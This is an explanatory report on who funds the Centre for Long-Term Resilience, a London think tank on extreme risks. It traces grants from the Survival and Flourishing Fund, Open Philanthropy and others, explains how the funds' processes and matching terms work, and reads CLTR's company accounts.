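# Philanthropic funding of the Centre for Long-Term Resilience

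## What the think tank is and how grants reach it

The Centre for Long-Term Resilience (CLTR) is a think tank in Whitehall, London, that advises the British government on extreme risks, meaning threats that could do great damage worldwide. It works on artificial intelligence, biosecurity, and how government assesses and manages risk. Its remit includes engineered pandemics and AI accidents in critical infrastructure but currently excludes nuclear war and extreme climate change, according to its *About* page. Much of its work is advising officials directly. Founders Pledge's *Centre for Long-Term Resilience*, a profile for donors from about 2023, credits CLTR with contributing to the Ministry of Defence's AI strategy and the 2023 Biological Security Strategy, and with helping to lengthen the horizon of the National Security Risk Assessment from two years to five. Founders Pledge is a charity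 that recommends CLTR to its members, so the profile makes a case for donating rather than providing an independent audit.

Angus Mercer and Sophie Dannreuther founded CLTR after working in government. Mercer, who trained as a lawyer, had been head of external affairs at the Department for International Development, according to *Angus Mercer*, a profile at Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER). Dannreuther had worked across seven departments, most recently as a strategy consultant at the Cabinet Office, according to CSER's *Sophie Dannreuther*. Several grant records use the organisation's legal name, Alpenglow Group Limited. Endole's *Alpenglow Group Limited*, a company data page, gives 11 November 2019 as the date of incorporation. Mercer became a director that day and Dannreuther in December 2020, according to Companies House's *ALPENGLOW GROUP LIMITED* page; she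 left the board at the end of 2024.

Alpenglow is a company limited by guarantee. Such a company has members instead of shareholders, so there are no shares on which to pay dividends. Each member promises to pay a fixed sum, often £1, towards the company's debts if it closes. Many British charities take this form, but CLTR does not have charity status.

Because CLTR is not a charity, donations to it do not qualify for Gift Aid, the scheme that lets a charity reclaim 25p in tax for each £1 a British taxpayer gives. A £100 gift is therefore worth £100 to CLTR, less PayPal's fee, where it could be worth £125 to a charity. On its donations page, CLTR also warns that gifts are not generally tax deductible. CLTR files its accounts at Companies House, the register of companies, rather than with the Charity Commission, the charity regulator for England and Wales. A small company can keep its income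 statement private at Companies House, and Endole lists CLTR's turnover as "unreported". Anyone who wants to know where the money comes from has to rely mostly on the funders' grant lists and CLTR's own annual reports.

### Receiving charities

The think tank's lack of charity status can complicate or block grants from large donors. Much large-scale giving goes through foundations and donor-advised funds. A donor-advised fund is an account at a charity. The donor pays money in, takes the tax relief immediately, and later advises the charity where to send the money. The charity must make sure the money is used only for charitable purposes. This is simple when it pays another charity, but paying a company, even a non-profit one, requires extra checks, and some funds refuse to do it.

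An organisation without charity status usually receives grants through a charity, which takes the money and passes it on. One of CLTR's main sources of money, the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF), depends on this arrangement. SFF recommends grants to funders, chiefly Jaan Tallinn, the Estonian programmer who helped to build Skype. Under its 2026 rules, SFF accepts a non-profit applicant only if it has charity status or if a charity hosts or sponsors it.

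The Survival and Flourishing Fund's (SFF) *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025) lists Tallinn as the source of CLTR's grant, Founders Pledge, Inc. as the receiving charity, and "General support of Centre for Long-Term Resilience" as the purpose. SFF describes itself as a website that organises recommendations, and leaves payment and any reporting requirements to a separate grantmaking body. That body pays Founders Pledge, Inc., the charity's American arm. Founders Pledge then pays Alpenglow Group Limited, after which CLTR can spend the money. The announcement doesn't give the date of the payment to Alpenglow or any fee that Founders Pledge might charge.

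The intermediary charity has changed. Longterm Wiki's *Grant* record lists the Centre for Effective Altruism for the first round of 2021, but this evidence is weak because Longterm Wiki is a secondary database and its automatic check compared the entry with a row from 2025. SFF's own tables list Founders Pledge for the 2023, 2024 and 2025 rounds.

Founders Pledge has two roles in CLTR's funding. The charity describes itself in CharityJob's *About Founders Pledge* as a community of entrepreneurs who sign a binding pledge to give away part of what they earn when they sell their shares, and Founders Pledge's *High-Impact Grantees Funded by Our Community* includes CLTR. A payment from Founders Pledge may therefore be its members' money, or it may be Tallinn's money passed on to CLTR. Adding SFF's recommendations to Founders Pledge's payments risks counting the same dollars twice.

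### The S-Process

SFF calls its method the S-Process, short for "Simulation Process", because participants can try out many ways of dividing the money before anyone commits to one.

An organisation starts by filling in a form, which also counts as a request for a speculation grant, an early payment that one trusted person, a "speculator", can approve in as little as a week. About 40 speculators share a budget of roughly $20 million, all of it from Tallinn, according to Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF's Speculation Grants Program*. They never hold the money. SFF records each speculator's budget in a spreadsheet and tops it up after the main round according to how highly their grants are valued in that round, which gives speculators a reason to predict which grants will be valued. A speculation grant is also the normal way into the main round, and more than 95% of the applications evaluated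 in past rounds had one.

SFF and the funder then invite recommenders to judge the applications. Twelve took part in 2025: six in a Main Track, three in a fairness track and three in a freedom track. They must at least skim every application that has a speculation grant. For each one they care about, they draw a curve showing how much good each further dollar would do, which SFF calls a marginal value function. The curves slope downwards because an organisation's first $100,000 might pay for a post it badly needs, and its fifth for something it could do without. The recommenders meet, vote on what to discuss, debate it, and revise their curves until the last meeting ends.

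Next, an algorithm cycles through the recommenders, each time allotting some money to whatever that recommender values most at that point (Survival and Flourishing Fund, 2023). The funder also draws curves, but for recommenders rather than applicants, to show how far it wants to defer to each one.

An invented example shows why taking turns matters. Suppose Ana and Ben are the only recommenders, and each directs $200,000 in blocks of $100,000. Three organisations have applied, and none can use more than two blocks. The figures are the value of each dollar in the first block, then in the second.

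| Invented example | Think tank | Laboratory | Newsletter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 1.0, then 0.7 | 0.5, then 0.4 | 0.2, then 0 |
| Ben | 0.3, then 0.2 | 0.9, then 0.6 | 0.8, then 0.1 |
| Average of the two | 0.65, then 0.45 | 0.7, then 0.5 | 0.5, then 0.05 |

Ana goes first and funds the think tank (1.0). Ben funds the laboratory (0.9). Ana's best remaining choice is the think tank again (0.7), and Ben's is now the newsletter (0.8). The think tank ends with $200,000, and the laboratory and newsletter with $100,000 each. The think tank receives the most because Ana rates it highly, even though Ben rates it very low. If the algorithm had used the average row instead, the laboratory would have received two blocks and the think tank only one.

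SFF's announcements explain that the system is meant to favour things that at least one recommender is excited to fund over things that everybody mildly likes. CLTR seems to have benefited from this. Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2024 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2024) shows that Main Track recommenders supplied more than nine-tenths of CLTR's total in that round, and they did so again in 2025. The published figures are broken down only by track, so the support may have come from one keen recommender or from all six.

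Since 2024 SFF has run a "Synthetic Mean Recommender", a simulated participant that uses the average of everyone's curves, much like the bottom row of the table. In 2025 it allotted CLTR nothing. The average view of CLTR may have been lukewarm, or the human recommenders may have already given it so much that another dollar seemed more useful elsewhere.

In 2025 the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) added matching pledges. An applicant can now ask for part of its award as a pledge, under which the funder adds a set amount for each dollar that outside donors give, up to a limit and before a deadline. The applicant picks a rate from $0.25 to $4 per outside dollar. Asking for a match improves the applicant's chances. According to SFF's *Matching grants for fundraising outside of the S-Process*, the algorithm estimates how much value the outside money would add and scales up the recommenders'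 curves for that applicant accordingly. Gifts from Tallinn, or from bodies he funds, do not count as outside money. CLTR took a small part of its 2025 award as a matching pledge, at $1 per outside dollar.

These extras change how much cash an award provides. Suppose the invented think tank with the $200,000 award had asked for the first $150,000 as an ordinary grant and the next $50,000 as a one-for-one match, and had already received a $40,000 speculation grant. Ignoring the boost for matching, SFF subtracts the speculation grant from the ordinary part, so $110,000 arrives after the round. The last $50,000 depends on outside donors. If they give only $20,000 before the deadline, the think tank gets $20,000 in matching funds, for a total of $170,000 from the funder, including the speculation grant.

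An early grant can also exceed the later recommendation. The organisation then keeps the early grant and gets nothing more, as happened with one part of CLTR's money in the second round of 2023.

Tallinn, the funder, can adjust the final amounts and make grants that the process did not endorse. In that same 2023 round, the recommenders' figures implied a grant of $223,000 to a research group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, but Tallinn had already decided on his own to give it $1 million. SFF also warns that some recommendations may never become grants if the logistics prove too difficult. Its tables are a good record of what Tallinn meant to give, but they don't confirm that the money was paid.

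### Open Philanthropy and Good Ventures

The American grantmaker Open Philanthropy, renamed Coefficient Giving in November 2025, recommended CLTR's largest known grant. Like SFF, it recommends grants, but it relies on its own staff, while SFF uses an algorithm and a changing panel. Its main funder has long been Good Ventures, the foundation of Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. Usually, Open Philanthropy's staff investigate an organisation and decide the amount, and Good Ventures or another body that holds the money pays it.

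It is not certain who paid CLTR. The grant appears in two almost identical entries, Open Philanthropy's *The Centre for Long-Term Resilience* and Good Ventures' *The Centre for Long-Term Resilience*, and both use the word "recommended". The second entry does not name a payer, but Good Ventures is the most likely one because the entry is in its own list. It is also unclear who promised the match funding that came with the grant, since both entries say that "we" will match CLTR's fundraising, which could mean either body.

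Good Ventures also lists CLTR itself as the recipient and names no receiving charity. It may have paid CLTR directly, since American law lets a private foundation fund an organisation that is not a charity, provided the foundation supervises how the organisation spends the money. Or the money may have gone through an intermediary that the entry leaves out.

The stated purpose of Open Philanthropy's grant and the SFF awards of 2023 to 2025 is general support, which a grantee may spend on any of its work, such as salaries, rent or a paper on biosecurity. A project grant pays for one named piece of work. CLTR likewise tells members of the public who make small donations that their money could support any of its activities, including its dealings with government.

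General support makes it hard to connect a donor with a particular report, because the money is pooled. It also removes the most obvious means of influence, paying for a study on a subject the donor chooses. CLTR also requires donors to accept in writing that they have no say over its results. But if one general grant pays a large share of the salaries, the whole organisation still has reason to care whether that donor renews it.

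General support can also come with conditions. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's 2026 rules require grantees, by default, to release their intellectual property under open licences. This is a light burden for a think tank that already publishes its reports.

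## The first grants, 2019 to 2023

It isn't clear who paid for CLTR's first year. The company dates from November 2019, but its earliest known grants are from the first half of 2021. The founders may have lived on savings or private gifts, or CLTR may have had earlier grants that haven't been found. It was certainly working before 2021, because the first funder to write about it described contacts CLTR had already made with researchers and policymakers.

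### The EA Infrastructure Fund

That funder was the EA Infrastructure Fund, which gave CLTR $100,000 with a payout date of 2 April 2021. The fund pools donations and spends them on projects that support effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with limited time and money. A small committee of fund managers chooses the grants. The EA Infrastructure Fund's *May 2021* (2021) reports 26 grants worth about $1.2 million, from 58 applications that passed an initial screening. CLTR's grant was the third largest. The grant's stated purpose, improving Britain's resilience to existential and global catastrophic risks, was broad enough to cover nearly everything CLTR did.

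Michelle Hutchinson, one of the managers, wrote the entry on CLTR. She thought it had done well so far at getting to know the relevant researchers and policymakers, and that concrete results were only starting to appear. CLTR also planned to grow and could use far more money than the fund was giving. Hutchinson called the $100,000 "preliminary" and said the fund would consider a larger grant in its next round if nobody else had filled the funding gap by then.

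Hutchinson's main doubt was whether research on humanity's long-run future would produce enough specific policy recommendations. CLTR planned to take that research to people in government, and without enough recommendations it would have good contacts but little to offer them. She wrote that such a shortage would be "a major block" on the whole plan.

The entry on CLTR contains no conflict-of-interest declaration. The fund did publish such declarations, and in the next entry, on a doctoral student at Oxford, it notes that the manager Max Daniel withdrew from the decision because of his job at the university. The lack of a declaration for CLTR is therefore some evidence that no manager had a conflict the fund thought worth declaring, though the fund never says so. CLTR also had a chance to see the entry, because the fund showed all its write-ups to grantees before publishing them.

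The larger grant doesn't seem to have followed. *May-August 2021* (Daniel, Shlegeris and colleagues, 2021) lists 42 further grants, none to CLTR. Two went to anonymous recipients, but one was for setting up a new organisation and the other for a laptop and monitor. The managers don't explain CLTR's absence. The most likely reason is that SFF had by then recommended ten times as much as the fund had given, which may have closed CLTR's funding gap. The fund was also short of money. Daniel and colleagues wrote that it had "functionally spent down its funds" and that grants to larger organisations were not really its focus.

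Some of the fund's donors were puzzled that it had funded CLTR. EA Funds, which runs the Infrastructure Fund, also runs a Long-Term Future Fund, which seems the natural funder for a think tank on extreme risks. In the comments on the EA Infrastructure Fund's report, one donor said he was delighted to see CLTR funded but hadn't expected this fund to do it, and that the surprise made him a little less likely to give to it again. He later withdrew the criticism after deciding that the fund's remit was wider than he had thought. Another commenter, Michael Plant, argued that if someone gives you £50 for a guide dog charity, you shouldn't pass it to a malaria charity just because you think malaria is the better cause.

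The managers gave two answers. Hutchinson said that CLTR made policymakers more likely to use the principles of effective altruism in their decisions, which was the fund's purpose. Jonas Vollmer, the committee's interim chair, said that CLTR had happened to apply to this fund and that moving applications between funds took time. Both answers can be true, but Vollmer's suggests that it mattered which fund CLTR applied to. Daniel added that the two funds' managers often disagreed about what was worth funding, so the same application might have failed at the other fund.

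The choice of fund also affects how many separate backers CLTR had. Tallinn was a large donor to the Long-Term Future Fund, with $675,000 recommended in the first half of 2021 alone, so a grant from that fund would have been partly his money, given indirectly. SFF's table for that round lists no grant from him to the Infrastructure Fund, whose $100,000 therefore looks like a more independent source, though a small one.

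### Four rounds of SFF money

SFF's first award to CLTR came in the same half-year and was much larger. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2021-H1 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2021) lists $1,013,000 from Tallinn for general support of Alpenglow Group Limited, more than a tenth of the $9.5 million listed for Tallinn. Only the Center for Applied Rationality, which teaches reasoning skills, and the discussion site LessWrong received more in that round. Two other British groups in the same field received far less. The announcement lists $145,000 for Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk and $171,000 for the All-Party Parliamentary Group for Future Generations, a cross-party group at Westminster.

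The award was large for a company less than two years old. Four of the round's six recommenders agreed to be named: Ben Hoskin, Katja Grace, Oliver Habryka and Adam Marblestone. Under the rules at the time, any recommender could veto the group's public endorsement of a grant. Since CLTR appears in the table, none of the six objected strongly enough to block its endorsement. They may not all have been keen, though, because the S-Process can produce a large award from one enthusiast. The cryptocurrency entrepreneur Jed McCaleb also took part in the round as a funder, but the table lists nothing from him for CLTR.

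Three more awards followed by the end of 2023.

| SFF round | Recommended for CLTR | Source | Receiving charity |
|---|---|---|---|
| First half of 2021 | $1,013,000 | Jaan Tallinn | Centre for Effective Altruism |
| Second half of 2021 | $885,000 | Jaan Tallinn | Centre for Effective Altruism |
| First half of 2022 | $908,000 | Not confirmed | Not confirmed |
| Second half of 2023 | $829,000 | Future of Life Institute, $769,000; Jaan Tallinn, $60,000 | Founders Pledge |

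The Survival and Flourishing Fund's table for the first round confirms that the Centre for Effective Altruism was the receiving charity. The fund's *SFF-2021-H2 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2021) lists the same charity, so the switch to Founders Pledge came between that round and the one in late 2023.

The 2022 award is the least certain of the four. The figure of $908,000 comes from secondary records, but it is consistent with another total. A page about CLTR on the EA Forum, effective altruism's main discussion site, puts SFF's support at over $2.8 million as of June 2022, and the first three awards in the table add up to $2,806,000. This match supports the size of the award but is weaker evidence that it was paid. According to the page, CLTR had "received" the money, but the total seems to come from adding up SFF's announcements, which record only what the funders meant to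 give.

### Counting the 2023 award once

The 2023 award is easy to miscount in a tally of CLTR's income. Most of the $829,000 came from the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit that works on the dangers of powerful technologies, especially AI. Tallinn helped found the institute, but it is a separate body with other donors, and it took part in this round as a funder, as Tallinn does.

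A researcher adding up CLTR's awards for that year could count the same money more than once. Starting with SFF's table, the researcher enters $829,000 under "SFF". If the institute's own list of grants shows $769,000 for CLTR, the researcher might take the institute for another donor and raise the total to $1,598,000. The researcher then finds that Founders Pledge paid CLTR and enters another $829,000 under its name. The total is now $2,427,000, nearly three times the real sum, even though every entry could be backed by a genuine record.

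The same money would appear in all three records, at different stages of its transfer. It is safest to count it by original source and treat everyone else as an intermediary. On that basis, the 2023 round has two entries, $769,000 from the institute and $60,000 from Tallinn.

Counting by source also avoids crediting Tallinn, SFF's main funder, with all of SFF's money. He provided all of it in the two 2021 rounds, but $769,000 in late 2023 came from somebody else. Attributing that sum to him would make CLTR look more dependent on him than it was.

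The Infrastructure Fund's $100,000 carries less of this risk because the fund chose the grant itself and paid it from pooled donations. The grant therefore can't be traced to individual donors.

### A foundation without a name

CLTR had another large backer besides SFF. According to the EA Forum page that mentions Founders Pledge's profile, CLTR's annual report for 2022 refers to more than £1 million from a private foundation. The page doesn't name the foundation, and says only that it focuses mainly on impact investing (investing for a social benefit as well as a financial return), the promotion of social responsibility, and grants that benefit low and middle-income countries. The foundation may have wanted privacy, as donors described this way often do, but that is a guess.

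At the average exchange rate for 2022, £1 million was worth about $1.2 million, more than SFF recommended for CLTR in any round up to the end of 2023. If the foundation gave this as a single grant, it was the largest known from these years, but if it paid in instalments over several years, its annual support may have been smaller than SFF's.

The foundation's described interests also differ from those of CLTR's other early backers, as they don't include AI, pandemics or the long-run future. The money may have been for work on global development or animal welfare. The EA Infrastructure Fund noted in 2021 that CLTR had also "looked a bit" into Britain's policies on both, and Mercer had worked at the Department for International Development. Alternatively, the foundation may have had wider interests than its description suggests. Without its name, outsiders can't check its grant list or see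 whether it had any interest in the policies CLTR advised on.

The same annual report names the Powoki Foundation as the donor of $100,000. Powoki's stated aim is to safeguard humanity from global challenges such as synthetic biology and advanced AI. This nearly matches CLTR's own programme, so Powoki's motives are obvious. The donor that gave more than ten times as much is still unnamed and known only by its interests.

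### Founders Pledge makes the case

In its August 2023 profile of CLTR, Founders Pledge argued that new technologies create risks that could be catastrophic if states mishandle them, and that governments often lack the expertise to manage these risks. It said that CLTR offers this expertise, along with specific proposals, and that Britain is influential enough for its policies to matter elsewhere.

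Besides advice and research, CLTR did what the profile calls "mainstreaming", which means getting politicians, journalists and other think tanks to take extreme risks seriously. According to the EA Forum's page, CLTR also helped to place outside experts in government and did "red-teaming" on policy decisions, which means looking for a plan's flaws in advance.

The case for CLTR's influence rests heavily on the defence AI and biosecurity strategies. Founders Pledge says the Ministry of Defence adopted many of CLTR's recommendations on AI, and that the biosecurity strategy also included CLTR's recommendations. For both claims, the profile links to the government's document and to a post on CLTR's own website.

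Those links can show that CLTR recommended something and the government later did it, but not that the government acted because of CLTR. This is especially uncertain for the biosecurity strategy because the Cabinet Office had put out a public call for evidence. Many scientists and institutes could have suggested the same measures, and officials may already have had some of them in mind. Testimony from the officials who drafted the strategy would be much better evidence, but it is hard to get because civil servants rarely say in public whose advice they took. CLTR probably contributed, given how closely it worked with the departments, but the profile doesn't give enough evidence to say how much.

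The profile partly addresses Hutchinson's worry from 2021 that research on the long-run future might not yield enough specific recommendations. By 2023, CLTR had published sets of policy proposals on AI, biosecurity and risk management, and could point to government strategies that resembled them. It was harder to tell whether ministers and officials would have done the same without CLTR.

The extra money was meant to help CLTR grow from nine staff towards fifteen. This makes sense for an organisation that mainly gives advice, because each adviser can brief only so many officials and follow only so many policies. Hiring also makes the funding harder to cut later, because the six extra salaries, unlike a research project, have no set end date, and CLTR had no known endowment or large commercial income to cover them.

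The amount raised by the recommendation is unknown. Founders Pledge gives no sum for CLTR in its public list of grantees, and says the list leaves out some of its grants.

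## The Open Philanthropy grant and what followed, 2024 to 2026

In August 2024 CLTR won its largest known grant, £4 million over three years from Open Philanthropy for general support. Spread evenly, that is about £1.3 million ($1.7 million) a year. The annual amount is more than SFF had recommended for CLTR in any single round, and well above any other recorded gift to CLTR, except perhaps the unnamed foundation's gift of more than £1 million.

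The Centre for Long-Term Resilience (CLTR) announced the grant on 10 October 2024, about two months after the award, in *New grant announcement and match fund now live*. Open Philanthropy had also agreed to match what CLTR raised from other donors, up to a further £3 million.

Open Philanthropy published almost nothing about why it made the grant. Its database entry, which Good Ventures repeats nearly word for word, describes CLTR in one sentence and notes that the grant fits two of the funder's focus areas, AI and biosecurity. The entry omits the share each programme contributed, what CLTR had proposed to do, what Open Philanthropy hoped to see after three years, and any doubts its staff had. In 2021, Michelle Hutchinson of the EA Infrastructure Fund had publicly explained her main worry about CLTR for a grant about one-fiftieth of the size. Open Philanthropy's staff may well have written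 a fuller case, but outsiders can't judge it.

CLTR's own reason, given in the announcement, was that there was "a crucial window of opportunity to shape the course of AI and biosecurity". This explains why CLTR wanted the money, but not why Open Philanthropy chose CLTR over another think tank or settled on £4 million.

The same database includes a three-year, $450,000 grant that Open Philanthropy recommended for the running costs of Brown University's Pandemic Center, which works on biosecurity. CLTR's grant was eleven times as large over the same length of time. Some of the gap may be because CLTR also works on AI, and because a university centre can often rely on its university for buildings and staff.

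### How the match works

Open Philanthropy would match the money CLTR raised from other donors pound for pound, adding up to £3 million.

| Other donors give | Open Philanthropy adds | CLTR's total, with the £4 million grant | Open Philanthropy's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Nothing | £4 million | 100% |
| £1 million | £1 million | £6 million | 83% |
| £3 million | £3 million | £10 million | 70% |
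| £4 million | £3 million | £11 million | 64% |

The match could have made CLTR either more or less dependent on Open Philanthropy. If other donors would have given their £3 million anyway, the match raised Open Philanthropy's share of the money in the table from 57% (£4 million of £7 million) to 70%. If they gave only because of the match, it lowered that share from 100% to 70%. The actual effect was probably somewhere in between.

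For a member of the public, the match more than made up for the lack of Gift Aid, since a matched £100 gift gave CLTR £200, before any payment fee. This assumes that Open Philanthropy would otherwise have kept its £100 or spent it elsewhere. If it would eventually have given CLTR the whole £3 million anyway, the donor's gift added only £100. Open Philanthropy hasn't explained what happens to any part of the match that CLTR doesn't claim.

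CLTR also says in its announcement that Open Philanthropy promised the match, which was unclear from the database entry. Good Ventures may still have supplied the money.

### Counting the grant

Open Philanthropy's database lists the grant as $5,119,246, which is the £4 million alone, converted to dollars. The match of up to $4,003,800 more appears only in the text of the entry that Open Philanthropy shares with Good Ventures, so anyone who totals the downloaded amounts will miss it. If CLTR claimed the full match, the total would be about $9.1 million, and the database figure would omit 44% of that.

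The two dollar figures also use different exchange rates, about $1.28 to the pound for the grant and $1.33 for the match, probably because the funder converted them on different days. Keeping both in pounds is simplest.

The grant is best recorded as £4 million committed, with up to £3 million more depending on what other people gave, rather than as £7 million. Longterm Wiki's automatic summary of CLTR's announcement wrongly describes CLTR as a funder inviting applications, rather than as the recipient of the grant.

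No published figure shows how much CLTR raised towards the match or how much Open Philanthropy paid. The match also has no published closing date, so a donor in December 2026 couldn't tell from the original terms whether a gift would still be doubled.

The biggest unknown is whether money from SFF counted towards the match. CLTR wrote that the match applied to "every £1 from other donors", which would include Jaan Tallinn, SFF's main funder. But SFF had already backed CLTR in four rounds and was likely to do so again, and a funder that wants a match to bring in new money has good reason to exclude money that was probably coming anyway. SFF's own matching scheme has such an exclusion.

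CLTR's income could differ by more than £1 million depending on whether the SFF grants counted toward the match. SFF recommended about $1.6 million for CLTR in 2024 and 2025 without a matching condition, which is roughly £1.2 million at the rate used for the match. If it all counted, CLTR would have received 40% of the £3 million in matching funds without finding any new donors. The original grant, the SFF money and the matching funds would then have totalled about £6.4 million. If none of it counted, the total would have been £5.2 million.

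### SFF's awards in 2024 and 2025

The Survival and Flourishing Fund recommended $1,083,000 for CLTR in its 2024 round, which took place in the second half of the year, at about the time of the Open Philanthropy grant. This was the fund's largest award to CLTR so far and the third largest in the round, after those to the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, and its sister organisation for political advocacy.

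The Survival and Flourishing Fund's recommended award to CLTR then fell by almost half, to $565,000 in 2025. More than twenty other applicants received larger recommendations that year. Tallinn funded the awards in both years.

| | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Recommended for all applicants | $19.01 million | $34.33 million |
| Recommended for CLTR | $1,083,000 | $565,000 |
| CLTR's share of the round | 5.7% | 1.6% |
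| Early speculation grant, included in CLTR's award | $110,000 | $40,000 |
| Matching pledge, included in CLTR's award | None | $38,000 |
| Left to pay after the round, with no matching condition | $973,000 | $487,000 |

SFF prints the speculation grants in brackets beside the main figure, which already includes them. CLTR's total for 2024 is therefore $1,083,000. Adding the bracketed grants would count them twice and give $1,193,000.

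SFF recommended 81% more in total in 2025 than in 2024, far exceeding the $10 million to $20 million it had planned to give, so a tight budget can't explain the drop in its support for CLTR. CLTR may have asked for less. The panel had also changed, and the S-Process can produce a very different result if one keen recommender leaves.

The Open Philanthropy grant is another likely cause. A think tank with £4 million already promised has probably filled its most important posts, which makes further donations less useful. CLTR announced the grant only in October, so the 2024 panel may not have known about it when it began work, but by 2025 it was common knowledge. SFF doesn't publish its recommenders' reasons, so this explanation is a guess.

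There is some evidence that the 2024 panel still saw room for more funding. After that round, the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) used its recommenders' curves to calculate where another $5 million or $10 million would have gone, and published the results for other donors. *Further Funding Opportunities Based on the SFF-2024 S-Process Round* (2024) suggests a further $180,000 in the smaller case and $370,000 in the larger one for a grantee that receives its money through Founders Pledge, Inc. This grantee is almost certainly CLTR, the only organisation in the round's main table to use that charity.

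These sums were suggestions to other donors, and no known grant followed from them. They show that the panel became less enthusiastic about CLTR as the amounts rose, since CLTR received 5.7% of the money in the actual round but would have received less than 4% of the extra money in either case.

SFF's $38,000 matching pledge in 2025 was much smaller than Open Philanthropy's offer but had the same one-for-one rate. It covered outside money that CLTR received by 30 September 2026. SFF hoped that such pledges would give its grantees a wider range of donors and make them more independent. CLTR took only 7% of its award as a matching pledge, while the Centre for the Governance of AI, another British-founded group that works on AI policy, took more than 90%. CLTR may have preferred guaranteed money because most of its costs are salaries.

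The deadline has passed. CLTR needed to raise only $38,000 from outside donors to claim the whole pledge, so it very probably did, but neither side has published the result. Until one does, the conservative figure for the 2025 round is $527,000.

With the 2025 award, SFF's six known recommendations for CLTR total about $5.3 million, including the part funded by the Future of Life Institute. Open Philanthropy's single grant of £4 million was worth nearly as much, not counting any matching funds.

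### A grant for one project

In February 2025 Sentinel Bio, a funder that works to prevent pandemics, gave CLTR $400,000 for work on AI-enabled biology. AI tools in this field can help design proteins or plan laboratory experiments. They could speed up the search for new medicines, but could also help someone make a dangerous pathogen.

Sentinel Bio's grant was for a specific project, unlike those from Open Philanthropy and SFF. If a new government wanted advice on how to organise its risk register, CLTR could immediately reassign an adviser paid from general funds. It would have to ask Sentinel Bio before using the project grant this way, because that grant paid for work on a different subject.

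A project grant is easier for outsiders to trace. If CLTR publishes a paper on AI-designed proteins, readers have a good idea who may have paid for it and can take that into account. But a think tank that relied on project grants would end up studying whatever interested its donors, even if it reached its own conclusions.

The difference is smaller in practice if CLTR would have done the work anyway. CLTR already covered both AI and biosecurity, and it could have used Open Philanthropy's grant to pay for a study of AI-enabled biology. Sentinel Bio's $400,000 would then free the same amount of general money, perhaps for a post in the risk management team, although the project grant would still be recorded as money for biology.

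It isn't clear whether Open Philanthropy matched this grant. Sentinel Bio was another donor, so its $400,000 could have qualified for about £300,000 in matching funds. But Open Philanthropy offered the match for general fundraising and might not have counted money tied to one project.

### The record to December 2026

CLTR's latest confirmed award came from the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) in 2025. Applications for SFF's next round closed on 22 April 2026, and SFF expected to announce its main recommendations that September. The round's Main Track alone had a budget of $10 million to $20 million. No figure for CLTR from that round has been confirmed. CLTR may not have applied, may have received nothing, or may have received an award that has yet to be traced.

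There is also no known second grant from Coefficient Giving, as Open Philanthropy is now called. That is less surprising, since the first grant still had months to run.

CLTR may also have received money from Longview Philanthropy, which advises large donors, or from funds that Founders Pledge manages, but neither has a confirmed grant to CLTR with an amount and a date in these years. SFF recommended $522,000 from Tallinn for Longview's general support in 2024, so a Longview grant to CLTR could include Tallinn's money.

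Any research that the UK AI Security Institute paid CLTR to do would need a separate heading, because the institute is part of the British government and its grants and contracts are public money, not philanthropy. Such work would make CLTR less dependent on a few rich donors, but it would also make CLTR a supplier to the government it advises. There is no confirmed amount for any such work.

Open Philanthropy's three-year grant should end in August 2027 if counted from the award date, or in October 2027 if counted from CLTR's announcement. Neither organisation has published an exact end date or a payment schedule, and no renewal is known.

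CLTR seems to have been preparing more bids well before then. In spring 2026 it advertised for a "Strategic Proposal Writer" on contract, with applications due by 3 April. Judging by its title, the job probably involved fundraising rather than policy proposals. To replace the Open Philanthropy grant at its average yearly rate, CLTR would need about £1.3 million a year from other sources, more than three times SFF's unconditional award in 2025.

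## What the accounts and disclosures show

CLTR ended its financial year on 30 November 2024 with £3.84 million in the bank and net assets of £272. Endole gives both figures, from accounts that CLTR filed in August 2025.

| At 30 November | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Cash | £2.76 million | £3.84 million |
| Total assets | £2.81 million | £3.93 million |
| Total liabilities | £2.80 million | £3.93 million |
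| Net assets | About £10,300 | £272 |
| Employees | 8 | 15 |

The 2023 column comes from subtracting Endole's changes from the 2024 figures. The number of employees almost doubled to fifteen, which Founders Pledge had said more money would allow.

### How a rich company can have no net assets

CLTR's net assets were close to zero, meaning that it owed almost exactly as much as it had. This is less alarming for a think tank that lives on grants than it would be for a shop, because the likeliest explanation is deferred income, which is money received for future work. Accountants treat it as a liability because the company still has to do the work.

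Suppose a think tank receives £3 million in January to cover three years, and spends £1 million in the first. Its accountants count £1 million as income, which matches the costs, and enter the other £2 million as a liability. At the end of the year, the think tank has £2 million in cash, £2 million in liabilities and no net assets. A year later, the cash and the liability have both fallen to £1 million, and net assets are still zero.

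CLTR's balance sheet fit this pattern in both years. Endole gives only a total for the liabilities, so deferred income is an inference that the notes to the accounts would have to confirm. The alternatives are weak, because an office of fifteen people is unlikely to owe nearly £4 million in bills and taxes, and a company with this much cash has little reason to borrow.

Charities normally count an unconditional gift as income as soon as they are entitled to it, even if they plan to spend it later. The Center on Long-Term Risk, a separate charity with a similar name, took in £3.38 million in 2022 and spent £1.72 million, a difference of £1.66 million, according to the Charity Commission's *Financial history CENTER ON LONG-TERM RISK*. If CLTR had treated its general grants the same way, its unspent money would probably appear as net assets. Either the terms of its grants tie the money to particular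 years, or its accountants spread the income for some other reason.

The distinction matters for CLTR's independence. Assuming each employee costs £100,000 a year including overheads, £3.84 million would fund fifteen people for about two and a half years. But CLTR has built up almost no reserves of its own. If the liabilities are deferred income, the money came from donors' advance payments, and some donors may have the right to ask for any unspent portion back.

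### Clues about the Open Philanthropy grant

Open Philanthropy's database entry for CLTR's largest grant, *The Centre for Long-Term Resilience General Support*, gives no payment dates, but the balance sheet suggests that the full £4 million did not arrive in August 2024. If it had, CLTR's cash would have risen from £2.76 million to £6.76 million, before any spending or other income. To finish the year with £3.84 million, CLTR would have had to spend £2.9 million, or nearly £200,000 per employee. It is more likely that Open Philanthropy pays in instalments or made its first payment after November.

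The balance sheet also does not seem to include the instalments still to come, since CLTR's assets other than cash came to only about £90,000, far less than those instalments. A reader of the accounts alone would therefore have missed most of the money CLTR could expect by 2027.

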